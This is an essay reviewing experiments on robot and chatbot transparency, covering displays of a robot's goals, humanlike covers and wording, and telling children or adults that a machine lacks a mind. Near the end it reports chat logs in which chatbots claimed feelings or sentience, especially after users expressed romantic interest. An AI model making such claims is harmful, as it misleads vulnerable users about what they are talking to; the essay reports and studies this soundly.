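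The diagram shows all six drives at once, including the ones that aren't running, so an observer can see what else the robot might do. A spoken account of the same process can cover only one thing at a time, and has to leave things out if the robot changes drives faster than it can talk. However, the observer can listen without looking away from the robot.

In his doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds* (2018), Wortham adds that the talking robot made people watching on video much more confident that they understood its behaviour. The visual display had barely changed video viewers' confidence. Greater confidence is welcome when accuracy also rises, as it did here. But people who feel sure they understand a robot have less reason to check, and Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones.

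A voice is a humanlike feature, so the muttering robot combined disclosure with a little humanlike design. The accuracy result is mildly encouraging because the voice evidently didn't cancel the benefit of what the robot said. The extra confidence is harder to interpret, since it could have come from the information or simply from hearing a machine talk. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having R5 say something irrelevant in the same voice, or by showing the original words as captions. If irrelevant speech also made people more confident, designers would have good reason to worry about giving robots voices.

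### Why accuracy stayed below 60 percent

Wortham never obtained an average accuracy above 59 percent in any of his experiments, including those that used a screen, a voice or, later, a bee-shaped cover on the robot. Some of these experiments were larger and recruited an international sample through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The visitors in Bristol who saw the display reached exactly 59 percent, if the maximum score was six.

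The 59 percent figure is an average score, not the share of people who understood R5. Someone who gave a partly accurate answer to every question would score 50 percent. Scores varied widely among those who saw the display, so some observers must have understood the robot fairly well while others hardly understood it.

The 59 percent result shows that a technically accurate display isn't enough to give most strangers an accurate mental model of a robot. A company that puts a robot in a shopping centre or a hospital corridor can't assume that visitors will understand it just because its goals are on a screen. But 59 percent shouldn't be treated as a limit on what people can learn about robots. Observers had only a few minutes with an unfamiliar machine and a diagram that nobody had explained to them. Someone who worked beside R5 for a week, or who first read one sentence about its purpose,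 would probably do better.

The low scores leave a later experiment plenty of room to detect an improvement from changing the robot's appearance.

### Understanding a robot better and still saying it thinks

Wortham and colleagues expected the display to make people less inclined to describe R5 in human terms, but among those who watched on video, the share who said that the robot was thinking rose from 36 to 65 percent. Their explanation is that people regard finding one's way around a room as easy, so they are surprised by how many steps it involves. A viewer who might have thought that R5 simply bumps around learns from the display that it is constantly choosing between several goals.

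If that is right, many of the people who answered yes had corrected an underestimate. Whether they were wrong depends on what they meant by "thinking", which a yes-or-no question couldn't show. Their answer was accurate if they meant that R5 uses its sensors to select between competing goals, but not if they meant that it is aware of the room or reasons about the bucket. Seeing the display hardly changed people's ratings of the robot's intelligence, which suggests that they meant the more modest of the two.

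In *What's that robot thinking?*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Wortham (2016) points out that people say a car does "not want" to start on a cold morning, or that a toaster "likes" burning toast. A driver who talks this way still treats the car as a machine and checks the battery. Such language becomes a problem when it leads to wrong expectations, for instance if a person relies on R5 to remember them because they believe it is "thinking" about them. An experimenter could test for such expectations by asking people who said the robot was thinking what it would do next and whether it could be bored or afraid. Without these questions, a rise in the number of people who say the robot is "thinking" is weak evidence that disclosure made people see more of a mind in it.

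There may also have been no rise at all. The p-value in the video experiment was 0.050, at the usual threshold, and the percentages correspond to 8 of 22 people without the display and 15 of 23 with it. If one person in the display group had answered differently, the p-value would have been clearly above the threshold. The difference in Bristol was in the same direction but only 10 percentage points, which chance could easily produce.

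### The same robot seen through a phone

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) again asked people whether R5 was thinking, this time with a new kind of display. Their phone app used augmented reality to show R5's plan next to the robot in the camera's view, with its drives listed in order of priority and lit up as they ran. Forty-five people, most without a technical background, watched R5 in a pen, about half of them with the app. Ten of 20 app users said the robot was thinking, compared with 11 of 21 people without the app.

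Across all three experiments, 57 percent of people who saw a display (40 of 70) said that R5 thinks, compared with 45 percent of those who did not see one (32 of 71). This comparison is rough because the settings and displays differed, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The most reasonable conclusion is that showing R5's goals did not stop people from saying that it thinks, and may have made them slightly more likely to say so.

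Other answers changed more. On five-point scales, app users rated R5 as more alive (3.27 against 2.39), more lively (4.14 against 3.30) and more friendly (3.77 against 3.17). Rotsidis and colleagues point out that R5 keeps selecting actions even when it appears to be stuck, and the app makes this visible. "Lively" therefore fairly describes a program that is always selecting actions, as "thinking" could. "Friendly" is harder to justify from a list of drives. That difference was also the weakest of the three, with a p-value of 0.041 in a study that compared the groups on many scales.

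Several people without the app called R5 "he", and nobody with the app did. Rotsidis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that app users anthropomorphised the robot less, even though they rated it as more alive. They don't report how many people used the word, so this is weak evidence at most. But it shows why a single question about thinking isn't enough to measure how much of a mind people see in a machine.

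The app may have affected people in ways that had nothing to do with R5's goals. Pointing a phone at a robot and watching labels appear around it is fun, which could make the robot seem friendlier. A control group using an app that showed something unrelated would have tested this. The study also provides less evidence about accuracy than the earlier ones did, because Rotsidis and colleagues don't give accuracy scores for the two groups. They quote a random selection of people's accounts, in which app users more often mention sensors, obstacles and detecting humans.

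Of the 20 app users, 17 said they would trust a robot like R5 in their home, compared with 11 of the 20 people who didn't use the app. The difference is statistically significant by the test Rotsidis and colleagues used, but it wouldn't have been if one person had answered differently. They suggest that the app reassured people by showing that R5 has no recording equipment. However, one app user they quote thought the robot was "Occasionally taking pictures", so at least one person saw the display and still believed R5 had a camera. Trust that grows while such a belief remains isn't the calibrated trust the researchers hoped for.

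### Measuring transparency by asking people

The R5 experiments tested understanding with questions written for that robot, so the scores are hard to compare with those from studies of other robots. In 2024, Angelopoulos and colleagues published a common scale for measuring how transparent a robot seems. It covers how confusing people find the robot, how well they think it explains itself and how predictable it seems. In the final test, 901 English, German or Italian speakers watched a video of the humanoid robot Pepper behaving either transparently or not. The transparent version scored about two standard deviations higher, a very large difference.

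People who saw the transparent version also trusted Pepper's competence more, were more willing to accept it and felt less anxious about it. They rated it higher on moral trust too, although that effect was smaller. People's impressions seem to go beyond what they have learned, since a robot can make its behaviour clear without showing that it has good intentions.

In an earlier stage with 322 people, the researchers separately varied how well a robot explained itself, how legible its behaviour was and how predictable it was. Improving any one of these raised people's scores on all three parts of the scale. For example, people felt that a more predictable robot also explained itself better. A designer therefore can't conclude from a high explanation score that the explanations are good.

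The scale records only people's impressions. A study could also ask them to describe the robot and grade their descriptions for accuracy, to find out how often people are confidently wrong and whether a voice or a face makes this more common.

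## Experiments that combine disclosure with a humanlike or animal-like robot

For his 2018 thesis, Wortham put a simple bee-like cover on R5 to find out whether a robot's appearance affects how well people understand it. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing the warehouse case, in which the robot's body changes and the information on its screen stays the same. Later researchers used humanoid robots such as Pepper, but they kept the body the same and changed what the robot said or displayed.

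### The bee cover

People thought the robot with a bee-like cover was more intelligent and likeable than the bare one, although the two behaved almost identically. They also understood it more accurately. Showing people what the robot's program was doing generally improved their understanding, but less so when the robot looked like a bee. Wortham suggests that an animal-like form "may attract closer visual attention". Someone who watches the robot more closely learns more from its behaviour but has less attention left for the display.

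A cover can therefore make a robot easier to understand and still reduce the benefit of its display. The table uses invented scores to show how this could happen.

| Invented accuracy scores (0 to 6) | Without display | With display | Gain from display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare robot | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Robot with bee cover | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

Here the cover cuts the display's benefit by almost half, yet people who see both understand the robot best. A designer who cares only about how well people end up understanding the robot would keep the cover, but would remove it if the last score were 3.1 instead of 3.6. Wortham's summary of the thesis gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

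The gain may also have been smaller because the display repeated what people had already noticed. Someone who watches R5 closely may see that it turns towards people and flashes its lights at them. When the display then highlights "Detect Human", that person learns little from it, even if they read it carefully. This overlap would be harmless, but a distracted person could miss something that only the display shows. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking people to list the goals they saw on the display. If people who watched the covered robot remembered as many goals as everyone else, distraction couldn't explain the result. Scores stayed well below the maximum, so the top of the scale can't have limited the gain.

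A humanlike cover might not have the same effects. A bee is quite a good hint about R5, which wanders around, turns away from obstacles and searches for something. One viewer thought the bare robot was making a 3D map of the room, which nobody would expect a bee to do. A human head suggests memory, conversation and curiosity, none of which R5 has, so it might make people's first guesses worse. It might also distract them more, because people tend to look at faces. The bee result shows that appearance can change how much people gain from a display, but not how large the change would be with a face, or whether a face would improve people's understanding at all.

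Wortham calls the cover a "trivial embellishment", which makes its effects more striking. A company that adds a friendly shell to a robot late in development, for marketing reasons, may not think to retest whether people can follow the status display. *Transparency for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Wortham, 2020) later gave the effects of appearance their own chapter, alongside chapters on real-time displays and the muttering robot.

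If distraction is the main problem, the display's position should matter. Visitors in Bristol had to look away from R5 to read its monitor, but people can see a screen on a robot's chest while watching its face.

### Watching the robot instead of its screen

*Here's Looking at You, Robot* (2023), a laboratory study, tested the effect of showing people additional information on a screen while they debated the footbridge dilemma with a robot. The dilemma is whether it is right to push one person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The additional information made the robot seem more competent, but didn't change how warm it seemed or how much of a mind people thought it had. Those two impressions did change between the start and the end of the debate, with or without the additional information.

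How much people trusted the robot was associated with changes in how they saw its mind and social qualities, but not with the information on the screen. When participants described the robot, they concentrated on its gaze and speech, and called it logical, unemotional and intentional. The researchers conclude that a screen may be of little use during a critical decision if people are busy reading intentions into the robot's eyes.

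This supports the idea that humanlike features compete with a display for attention, although people must have noticed the screen to some extent, since it changed their ratings of competence. The experiment also didn't include a version of the robot without a gaze to follow. A moral debate takes concentration, so people might have ignored the screen just as much while arguing with a loudspeaker.

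### Changing the robot's words but not its body

Zhong and colleagues (2023) varied disclosure and humanlike wording independently to test whether a healthcare robot could follow ethical guidelines on both and still do its job. Women with children each watched one of four videos in which the robot Pepper screens Mary, a pregnant woman played by an actress, for depression around childbirth. Pepper asks for permission to use data from Mary's phone app and makes a first assessment. Mary then fills in a standard ten-question form and talks about her answers. Pepper concludes that she is at high risk and recommends a follow-up visit with a doctor, which Mary refuses.

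The researchers made 23 changes to the script to vary how humanlike Pepper sounded. In the humanlike version, Pepper spoke as a member of the medical team, while in the machine-like version it spoke as a device that other people had programmed.

| | Machine-like wording | Humanlike wording |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "it's good that you came today" | "I'm happy to see you today" |
| Advice | "It is recommended that you meet with a specialist" | "I would like to recommend that you meet with a specialist" |
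| Terms for its work | data, algorithms | information, calculations |

Nine more changes varied disclosure. With fuller disclosure, Pepper told Mary that she had scored 13 out of 30 on the form, that the clinic usually refers mothers who score 10 or more, and that it had also considered her tone of voice. With minimal disclosure, it mentioned the form and the conversation but left out the score, the cut-off and her tone of voice.

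The image on Pepper's screen also differed. With minimal disclosure, it was a cartoon of the stages of pregnancy with Mary's current week highlighted. With fuller disclosure, it was a chart of how much each answer in the phone app had contributed to Pepper's first assessment. Engineers call these contributions SHAP values. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction and measures how much the prediction moves as each answer is added to the others. Because the size of the move can depend on which answers are already in, the method averages it over every possible order. The contributions then add up exactly:

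prediction for Mary = average prediction + sum of the contributions of her answers

Suppose the average risk is 20 percent. If poor sleep contributes 15 points, frequent worry contributes 10 and regular walks take off 5, Mary's predicted risk is 40 percent. The chart draws each contribution as a bar that begins where the last one ended. A viewer who can read it learns which answers most affected the prediction, but not whether the model weighted them correctly. The chart covers only the first assessment, while Pepper's final advice was also based on the form and the conversation.

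### Planned tests and later exploration

The analysis included 147 women, 95 of them South African and 31 British. Zhong and colleagues excluded another 58 people, including 23 whose written answers about how the robot worked didn't seem serious. Those answers were also the measure of understanding, so the exclusions may have made the remaining group look slightly better informed than it was.

In the planned analysis, the four groups didn't differ reliably in how humanlike or likeable they found Pepper, or on any of five trust scales. They also gave similar answers about whether Pepper was clear, appropriate or deceptive. They did differ in how much they agreed with Mary's refusal to see a doctor (p = 0.03), but no two groups differed reliably after correction for six comparisons.

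Only the ratings of how humanlike Pepper seemed were suitable for the standard test of an interaction between wording and disclosure, and the result was not significant (p = 0.16). Because the test covered only those ratings, it cannot show whether humanlike wording makes people learn less from what Pepper discloses.

Zhong and colleagues then pooled the groups in an exploratory analysis to compare viewers who saw fuller disclosure with those who saw minimal disclosure, and did the same for wording. Viewers who saw fuller disclosure agreed more with Pepper's advice (p = 0.004), by about half a standard deviation. They also more often said that its reasoning was clear (p = 0.04) and rated it as more benevolent (p = 0.03). Humanlike wording had no detectable effect on any of these measures. The analysis made about twenty comparisons without correcting for their number, so one false positive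 would be expected at the usual threshold. The effect on agreement is fairly convincing, especially because the planned test pointed the same way, but the effects on clarity and benevolence could easily be due to chance.

Greater agreement with Pepper doesn't show that viewers relied on it appropriately, because its advice was sensible in all four videos, given the facts in the script. Viewers who heard that Mary had scored 13, against a cut-off of 10, had a good reason to want her to see a doctor, so disclosure may have persuaded them by giving them evidence. But the experiment can't rule out that an explanation with the same chart and a wrong score would have persuaded them too.

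### What viewers thought Pepper had used

To measure understanding, Zhong and colleagues asked viewers what they thought the robot had used to make its prediction. Two people marked whether each answer mentioned the phone data, the form and Mary's tone of voice, and whether it avoided mistakes such as saying that Pepper had analysed the content of the conversation. These marks weren't consistent enough with each other to combine into a single accuracy score, so the researchers analysed each one separately and published full counts for two.

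| Viewers who mentioned | Machine-like, minimal disclosure | Machine-like, fuller disclosure | Humanlike, minimal disclosure | Humanlike, fuller disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's tone of voice | 1 of 41 (2%) | 18 of 38 (47%) | 1 of 31 (3%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |
| The form she filled in | 26 of 41 (63%) | 20 of 38 (53%) | 25 of 31 (81%) | 28 of 37 (76%) |

Pepper mentioned tone of voice only in the versions with fuller disclosure, so we would expect disclosure to raise the figures in the first row. More surprisingly, well over half of the people who heard about tone of voice left it out of their answers. Fuller disclosure had no significant effect on how many people held false beliefs about what Pepper used.

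The first row contains a possible sign that humanlike wording weakens disclosure. Fuller disclosure raised the share of viewers who mentioned tone of voice by 45 percentage points when Pepper spoke like a machine, but by only 24 points when it spoke like a person. This 21-point difference has a margin of error of about 23 points, so it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Framing could explain such a difference. Viewers may forget to list tone of voice because they expect a colleague on the medical team to notice how a patient sounds, but find it worth mentioning when a machine analyses someone's voice.

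I would not put much weight on this, though, because nobody predicted it and the second row gives no support to it.

Fuller disclosure slightly reduced mentions of the form with both humanlike and machine-like wording, but the reduction was smaller with humanlike wording. Overall, 78 percent of those who heard Pepper use humanlike wording mentioned the form, compared with 58 percent of those who heard machine-like wording. Zhong and colleagues describe this as a borderline improvement in understanding.

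The question's wording may have lowered the scores. Pepper made one prediction from the phone data and reached another conclusion after the form and the conversation. A viewer who thought "the prediction" meant the first one could correctly answer "her phone data" and get no credit for the rest. Separate questions about the two assessments would have avoided this.

Zhong and colleagues found no evidence of tension between disclosure and humanlike design, and conclude that designers can use humanlike dialogue with little ethical risk. But the experiment was a weak test. The humanlike wording didn't make Pepper seem any more humanlike (p = 0.48), so the two groups barely differed in the perception that was supposed to interfere with disclosure. The researchers suspect that Pepper's face and body had already determined how human it seemed. They had also kept enough natural language in the machine-like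 version for a smooth conversation, and avoided making the humanlike version a caricature.

Conversely, there was some reason to expect disclosure to make Pepper seem less human. *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) had raised this concern about robots for children. Zhong and colleagues found no reliable effect of disclosure on how humanlike Pepper seemed (p = 0.14), though they think a larger sample might have revealed one.

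### Showing Pepper's goals

*Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024) is a pilot study that applied the method of the R5 experiments to Pepper, a humanoid robot. The researchers included Bryson, who had worked on R5. Participants met Pepper in person, and the researchers examined whether displaying its goals and behaviour changed how intelligent and humanlike it seemed and how much agency people thought it had. Mellmann and colleagues note that researchers generally expect disclosure and anthropomorphism to work against each other, but have hardly studied the relationship.

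The preliminary result suggests that people attribute more agency to Pepper when they can see its goals. Like the people who said R5 was thinking, they may have taken a list of goals as proof of a will, or they may have correctly learned that the robot selects its own actions. Ratings of agency can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The pilot used only a humanoid robot, so it couldn't show whether the display would have had a different effect if the robot had been plain. Mellmann and colleagues presented it as preparation for a larger experiment on how disclosure and anthropomorphism interact. The project's website describes only the pilot.

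### People who anthropomorphise less often do better

Two experiments from Bielefeld University in Germany studied people observing human-robot interactions. In *Why robots should be technical* (2020), 122 people watched videos of someone failing to teach a robot the word "cup". In one, the person held the cup with its marker facing the wrong way, so the camera couldn't identify it. In another, the person said "It is a cup" when the robot could only process "This is a cup". In the third, the person named the cup before showing it.

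People who could explain all three failures rated the robot 0.8 points less humanlike on a five-point scale than people who could explain none. The researchers called the robot Johnny, but they wrote their instructions to avoid human comparisons, for instance by saying that the microphone processes speech rather than that the robot hears.

The live display of the robot's internal state helped only alongside the instructions. The researchers say the display alone made things worse, but the difference from no help at all was not statistically significant (p = 0.75 across the three failures). This is a clear interaction between two kinds of disclosure, rather than between disclosure and the robot's appearance. A designer should check whether anyone has explained a display that doesn't work before blaming the robot's face.

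In 2021, Hindemith and colleagues had 81 people teach a simulated robot the names of three areas in an apartment. Fifty-four succeeded within the half-hour limit, and they tended to rate the robot as less humanlike than the 27 who failed did. The paper gives the p-value for this difference as 0.0518 in one place and 0.0158 in another, and the published test statistic fits the smaller figure. People who saw the robot as more humanlike also rated the system as easier to use, even though they tended to do worse at the task.

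Hindemith and colleagues believe that anthropomorphism caused some of the failures, because people expected the robot to be as flexible as a person. They acknowledge that failure could instead have caused the anthropomorphism. That would fit Waytz and colleagues' earlier finding that people see more of a mind in gadgets they can't predict. To find out which is right, an experimenter would have to vary how humanlike the robot seems, which neither Bielefeld study did.

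The display in the 2021 study may itself have misled people, because it included a chat window modelled on WhatsApp. Messages turned green if the robot could interpret them and red if it couldn't. Many of those who failed wrote to the robot as if it were a chatbot that would always reply, and ignored a button that listed the commands it understood. The researchers think the familiar window misled them. If so, the humanlike cue was in the disclosure rather than the robot's body, and a designer could have removed it without changing the robot.

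### How many people a proper test would need

The three experiments that bear most directly on the question differ in what they changed and what they measured.

| | Wortham, 2018 | Zhong and colleagues, 2023 | Mellmann and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in design | Bare robot or bee-like cover | Machine-like or humanlike wording | None |
| Change in disclosure | Robot's internal processing shown or not | Minimal or fuller explanation | Goals shown or not |
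| Main outcomes | Accuracy, perceived intelligence, liking | Agreement with advice, trust, inputs recalled | Perceived intelligence, anthropomorphism, agency |
| Evidence on the interaction | Disclosure added less accuracy with the cover | No reliable interaction, but a weak test | Cannot test it |

An interaction is much harder to detect than the effect of a display alone, because it is a difference between two differences and includes the random error from all four groups. If each group has n people and scores are in standard deviations, the standard error of the interaction is 2/√n. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of size d at the usual threshold, d must be about 2.8 times as large as the standard error, which gives

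n = (5.6 / d)²

Zhong and colleagues had about 37 people in each group, enough to detect an interaction of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, but the average effect of disclosure on agreement was 0.46. If disclosure had an effect of that size with machine-like wording and none with humanlike wording, an experiment this small would have detected the difference less than a third of the time.

Mental model accuracy is a more promising outcome because displays have a larger effect on it. In 2017, Wortham and colleagues found that a display improved accuracy by roughly 0.9 standard deviations for the bare R5 robot. An experiment with four groups would need about 40 people in each to detect whether adding a face eliminated this gain. To detect whether the face halved the gain, it would need about 155 in each, or 620 in total. That is around sixteen times as many people as an experiment needs to show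 that the display works on the bare robot. Recruiting that many people to watch videos online is feasible, but bringing them to meet a robot would be expensive.

No published experiment appears to have independently varied a robot's humanlike appearance and its disclosure of how it works, then measured how accurately people understood it. Such an experiment could use a robot like R5 with a removable head, and play the same recorded run of its program in every condition so that its behaviour is identical rather than "almost identical". It should also include a cover that is as eye-catching as the head but doesn't resemble anything alive, such as a brightly striped box. If the box reduced the benefit of the display as much as the head did, the cause would be distraction, and a plainer robot or a better-placed screen would solve the problem. If only the head reduced it, and people could still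 recite the goals they had seen, they would be misinterpreting what they read because the robot looked human.

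## Experiments that tell people a robot has no human mind

A designer who worries that people will misread a robot's screen can tell them what the robot lacks. The warehouse robot might carry a sign that reads, "This robot does not feel shy. It stops when a sensor detects you." The sign rules out one specific mistake, whereas a list of goals leaves the worker to decide whether a machine with goals also has feelings. R5's display may even have made people slightly more likely to say that R5 was thinking, and in *Here's Looking at You, Robot* extra information on a screen didn't change how much of a mind people saw in the robot.

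However, a denial corrects only the mistakes that the designer thought of. A worker who believes the sign may still not know where the robot will go next. Experiments with denials therefore mostly measure whether people believe the robot has a mind, and provide little evidence about whether they understand what it is doing.

### Fourteen interruptions

In 2020, van Straten and colleagues tested how 144 children aged 8 and 9 at Dutch primary schools responded to being told that a robot lacks human capacities. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, which chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times, telling half the children what robots lack and the other half unrelated facts of almost the same length. Nao said the same things to both groups and never claimed to have human capacities.

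The researchers took their list of missing capacities from a philosophical account of personhood. The list covered intelligence, self-consciousness, emotion, social understanding and the ability to form an identity. When Nao asked about the child's favourite colour, for example, the experimenter explained that machines don't like or dislike anything. Children in the other group heard that there are more colours than anyone could think of.

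Some of the interruptions demonstrated Nao's limits. Nao had prepared lines about fries and pancakes, so the experimenter told the child to answer "pizza", and Nao couldn't respond properly. Later she turned Nao to face the other way. It kept talking, then pointed as if the child were still in front of it.

A second researcher then asked the children to rate how well various statements applied, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in their answers that is accounted for by what the experimenter had told them (partial eta squared).

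| Measure | Example statement | Unrelated facts | Told what Nao lacks | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism, specific capacities | "Nao can think for itself" | 3.53 | 1.60 | 69% |
| Anthropomorphism, general | "Nao is a kind of person" | 3.53 | 2.22 | 54% |
| Animacy | "Nao is alive" | 2.95 | 1.79 | 32% |
| Similarity | "Nao thinks like me" | 2.74 | 1.89 | 26% |
| Trust | "I feel that Nao is honest" | 4.33 | 3.89 | 8% |
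| Social presence | "It felt as though I was with a person" | 3.78 | 3.46 | 3% |
| Closeness | "Nao is a friend" | 3.89 | 3.75 | 1% |

Every difference except the one in closeness (p = 0.24) was statistically significant. The first difference is very large for a psychology study, but the questions behind it nearly repeat the script. A child who had just heard that robots can't think on their own could say from memory that Nao can't think for itself. Van Straten and colleagues used the general scale to check whether children were answering from memory, but that scale also covers whether Nao is like a machine, which the experimenter had said several times. The fall in animacy is better evidence of a change in belief, because she never said that Nao wasn't alive, and children seem to have worked that out from the rest of what she said.

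The correction was also incomplete. The children placed Nao on a nine-point line from human (1) to machine (9). The average was 5.03 without the information and 6.00 with it, so even children who had watched Nao talk while facing the wrong way placed it, on average, only slightly closer to machine than to human.

They also got the wrong idea of what controlled Nao. The experimenter told them that its internal computer determined everything it did, but an assistant was operating it remotely, and most children didn't notice. She also said that Nao didn't know they were there, although its face tracking was on. Face tracking isn't awareness in the human sense, but a child who took her literally might not expect the robot to register their presence at all.

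### Why explaining the machinery had changed so little

Earlier attempts to correct children's beliefs about robots had mostly failed. Van Straten and colleagues describe one in which children played with a robot, and researchers then explained its technology and let the children control it. This didn't reduce the children's sense of companionship. In another, children who watched someone program a robot still thought it had feelings and free will. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund and colleagues introduced a robot to children as either a friend or a machine. They expected children who met the "friend" to look at it more and behave more politely. The introduction slightly affected where children looked, but not how polite they were or whether they said the robot could think and feel.

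Van Straten and colleagues suggest that children think a machine built by people can also have a mind. If so, telling a child that Nao is made of plastic and wires will not change the child's belief that Nao gets sad. Someone also has to explain that plastic and wires can't be sad, as the experimenter did.

The measures could also explain the difference. The earlier studies used group discussions, open questions or yes-or-no answers, which can miss a shift from "definitely" to "maybe". The team's next experiment suggests that facts about how a robot works can have some effect. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 met Nao, and some could see that a person was controlling it. Those children thought it less autonomous and anthropomorphised it less, but they considered it just as alive and trusted it just as much. The researchers also varied whether Nao described itself. Children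 who heard its description felt less similar to it but no less close.

Age may also matter. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 287 children aged 6 to 9 humanoid robots that looked identical but were described as having different mental capacities. Children began to judge the robots differently based on these descriptions between ages 7 and 8, and the differences grew with age. For factual questions, they preferred to trust a robot that could think and perceive over one with social and emotional capacities, but they showed no such preference for social questions. The children in the 2020 experiment were therefore just old enough to use what the experimenter told them, and the same script might have much less effect on a five-year-old.

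### Staying friends with a machine

Children who had heard repeatedly that Nao feels nothing were about as willing as the others to call it a friend. Van Straten and colleagues point out that children of this age also feel close to television characters, animals and imaginary companions, so closeness may not depend on believing that the other party is human or even alive. Another possible reason is that Nao responded the same way whatever the experimenter said. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, a review of earlier experiments, found that children feel closer to robots that respond well to them.

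But closeness may have fallen by an amount too small for the experiment to detect. The researchers chose a sample that could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, and the measured difference in closeness was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The margin of error allows for a true fall of up to 0.38 points, almost as large as the measured fall in trust.

In a larger experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot, which told half of them that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. Those children did feel less close to the robot and trusted it less. In the analysis, a drop in anthropomorphism accounted for both effects, although the link between anthropomorphism and closeness is only a correlation. In 2020 the team had deliberately given these lines to the experimenter, partly because a robot that lists what it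 lacks sounds as if it knows itself. Evidently a robot's own denial that it has a mind can still reduce anthropomorphism. A later poster from Ruhr West University of Applied Sciences, *When Robots Spill the Beans* (2025), also addresses robots' transparency declarations.

We don't know how long such effects last. In the 2020 experiment, children answered the questions right after a single meeting in which an adult had corrected them more than once a minute. At home, a child would hear far more from the robot than from anyone offering corrections. The belief that Nao has feelings might return after a week of friendly conversation, or it might fade further as the child found more questions Nao couldn't answer.

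### Whether lower trust is a loss

Trust fell by 0.44 points on average, but it varied almost twice as much among children who had heard what Nao lacks. Some must have lost a lot of trust while others lost little or none. According to Van Straten and colleagues, the children may have stopped thinking of Nao as kind and honest, or they may have suspected Nao of hiding what the experimenter revealed. That suspicion would have replaced one misconception with another, since a robot without a mind can't keep secrets on purpose.

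One of the four trust questions was whether Nao could keep the child's secret. An assistant was operating the robot and might well have learned any secret told to it, so there was good reason for doubt. The children had no way of knowing this, so any who doubted Nao did so for a different reason.

Lower trust of this kind needn't make a robot less useful. *Technological and interpersonal trust in child-robot interaction* found that children distinguished between trusting a robot as a piece of technology and as they would a person, though some gave technological reasons for personal trust. A child might reason, for example, that Nao will keep a secret because nobody has programmed it to tell. The 2020 questions were mainly about personal trust. A child who stops expecting loyalty from a robot has corrected a mistake, but would lose out by also starting to ignore a robot tutor's correct answers.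 To find out whether that happens, researchers would need to record when children follow a robot that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

### Reminding adults that a chatbot is not a person

For adults, the practical question is whether chatbots should keep reminding people that they are talking to a machine. New York and California already require some chatbots to do so. Researchers quoted in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) recommend such reminders to reduce dependence, and say some users don't know that chatbots aren't real.

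Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute that it helps to remind people they're talking to a chatbot. In a February 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people who seek out a chatbot for company already know what it is and become attached anyway. They think a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone, in extreme cases to the point of suicidal thoughts. It could also strengthen the attachment, since people confide in chatbots partly because they assume a machine won't judge them, and confiding makes people feel closer. MSUToday (2026) adds that users who confide more also give away more private information.

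The evidence on confiding is mixed. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots that used the same language. They revealed more to the one they believed was human. This suggests that reminding people a chatbot isn't human might make some of them more guarded, although first conversations with strangers don't reliably predict how people behave after months with a companion.

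Users also differ in what they believe. In *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), people with deep attachments to chatbots denied that the chatbots were sentient, so a reminder would tell them nothing new. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), every participant wrote as if the chatbot was sentient. These people did have a belief to correct, but in all but one of their chat logs the chatbot had claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. It was 3.9 times as likely to make or imply such a claim within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest. A reminder at the top of the window would have to compete with these claims, and stopping the chatbot from making them would probably help more.

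*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) tested something close to a reminder that an AI has no mind. In the experiment, 46 adults read a description of Jackie, a companion on the app Replika, before chatting with it for 15 minutes. Half read that Jackie's warmth was "based on their deep mind and emotion", and half read that there was no mind or emotion behind it. Afterwards, 12 of the 23 people in the first group agreed with a description of Jackie as a warm, empathetic entity, compared with 6 of 23 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The first group rated Jackie as better able to connect with them (p = 0.04), but no better able to inspire or fulfil them. Banks and Li report a difference in connection ratings of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, but their test results imply about 0.8.

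Banks and Li suggest that mandatory reminders might deprive people of worthwhile companionship. Their experiment can't show this, because nobody chatted with Jackie after reading a neutral description. Praising Jackie's mind could have produced the whole gap by raising the ratings, with the denial having no effect.

The results also show why findings from children may not carry over to adults. Before reading anything about Jackie, the adults rated AI's capacity to feel at only 2.31 out of 7, so a denial couldn't lower their belief much further. Children of 8 or 9 start with stronger beliefs, are still learning to tell fiction from reality in the media, and are probably more willing to believe what an adult tells them about a robot.

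Adults may also respond differently to a robot on a screen than in person. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter and colleagues (2020) found that the way they introduced a robot changed how much of a mind people attributed to it in an online experiment, but not in a real-world one. They tentatively suggest that a real encounter gives people much more information than the introduction does.

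A chatbot can also constantly remind users that it is a machine by not talking like a person. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), an inventory of ways to make generated text less humanlike, includes a 2023 proposal to replace "I" with "Language models" and to mention the training data. The proposal did not include any measurement of its effect on users.

### The missing plain robot

*Transparent interactions* (Setzmann, 2024), a master's thesis, is one of the few studies to vary both humanlike design and disclosure of machine status. In it, 192 people watched recorded conversations with a customer-service chatbot, which varied in whether it looked human, sounded human and disclosed that it was artificial. Disclosure increased trust in the chatbot's ability and good intentions, the opposite of what happened with Nao. Customers may see such a disclosure as honest, but a child may not see an adult's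 correction of a playmate that way.

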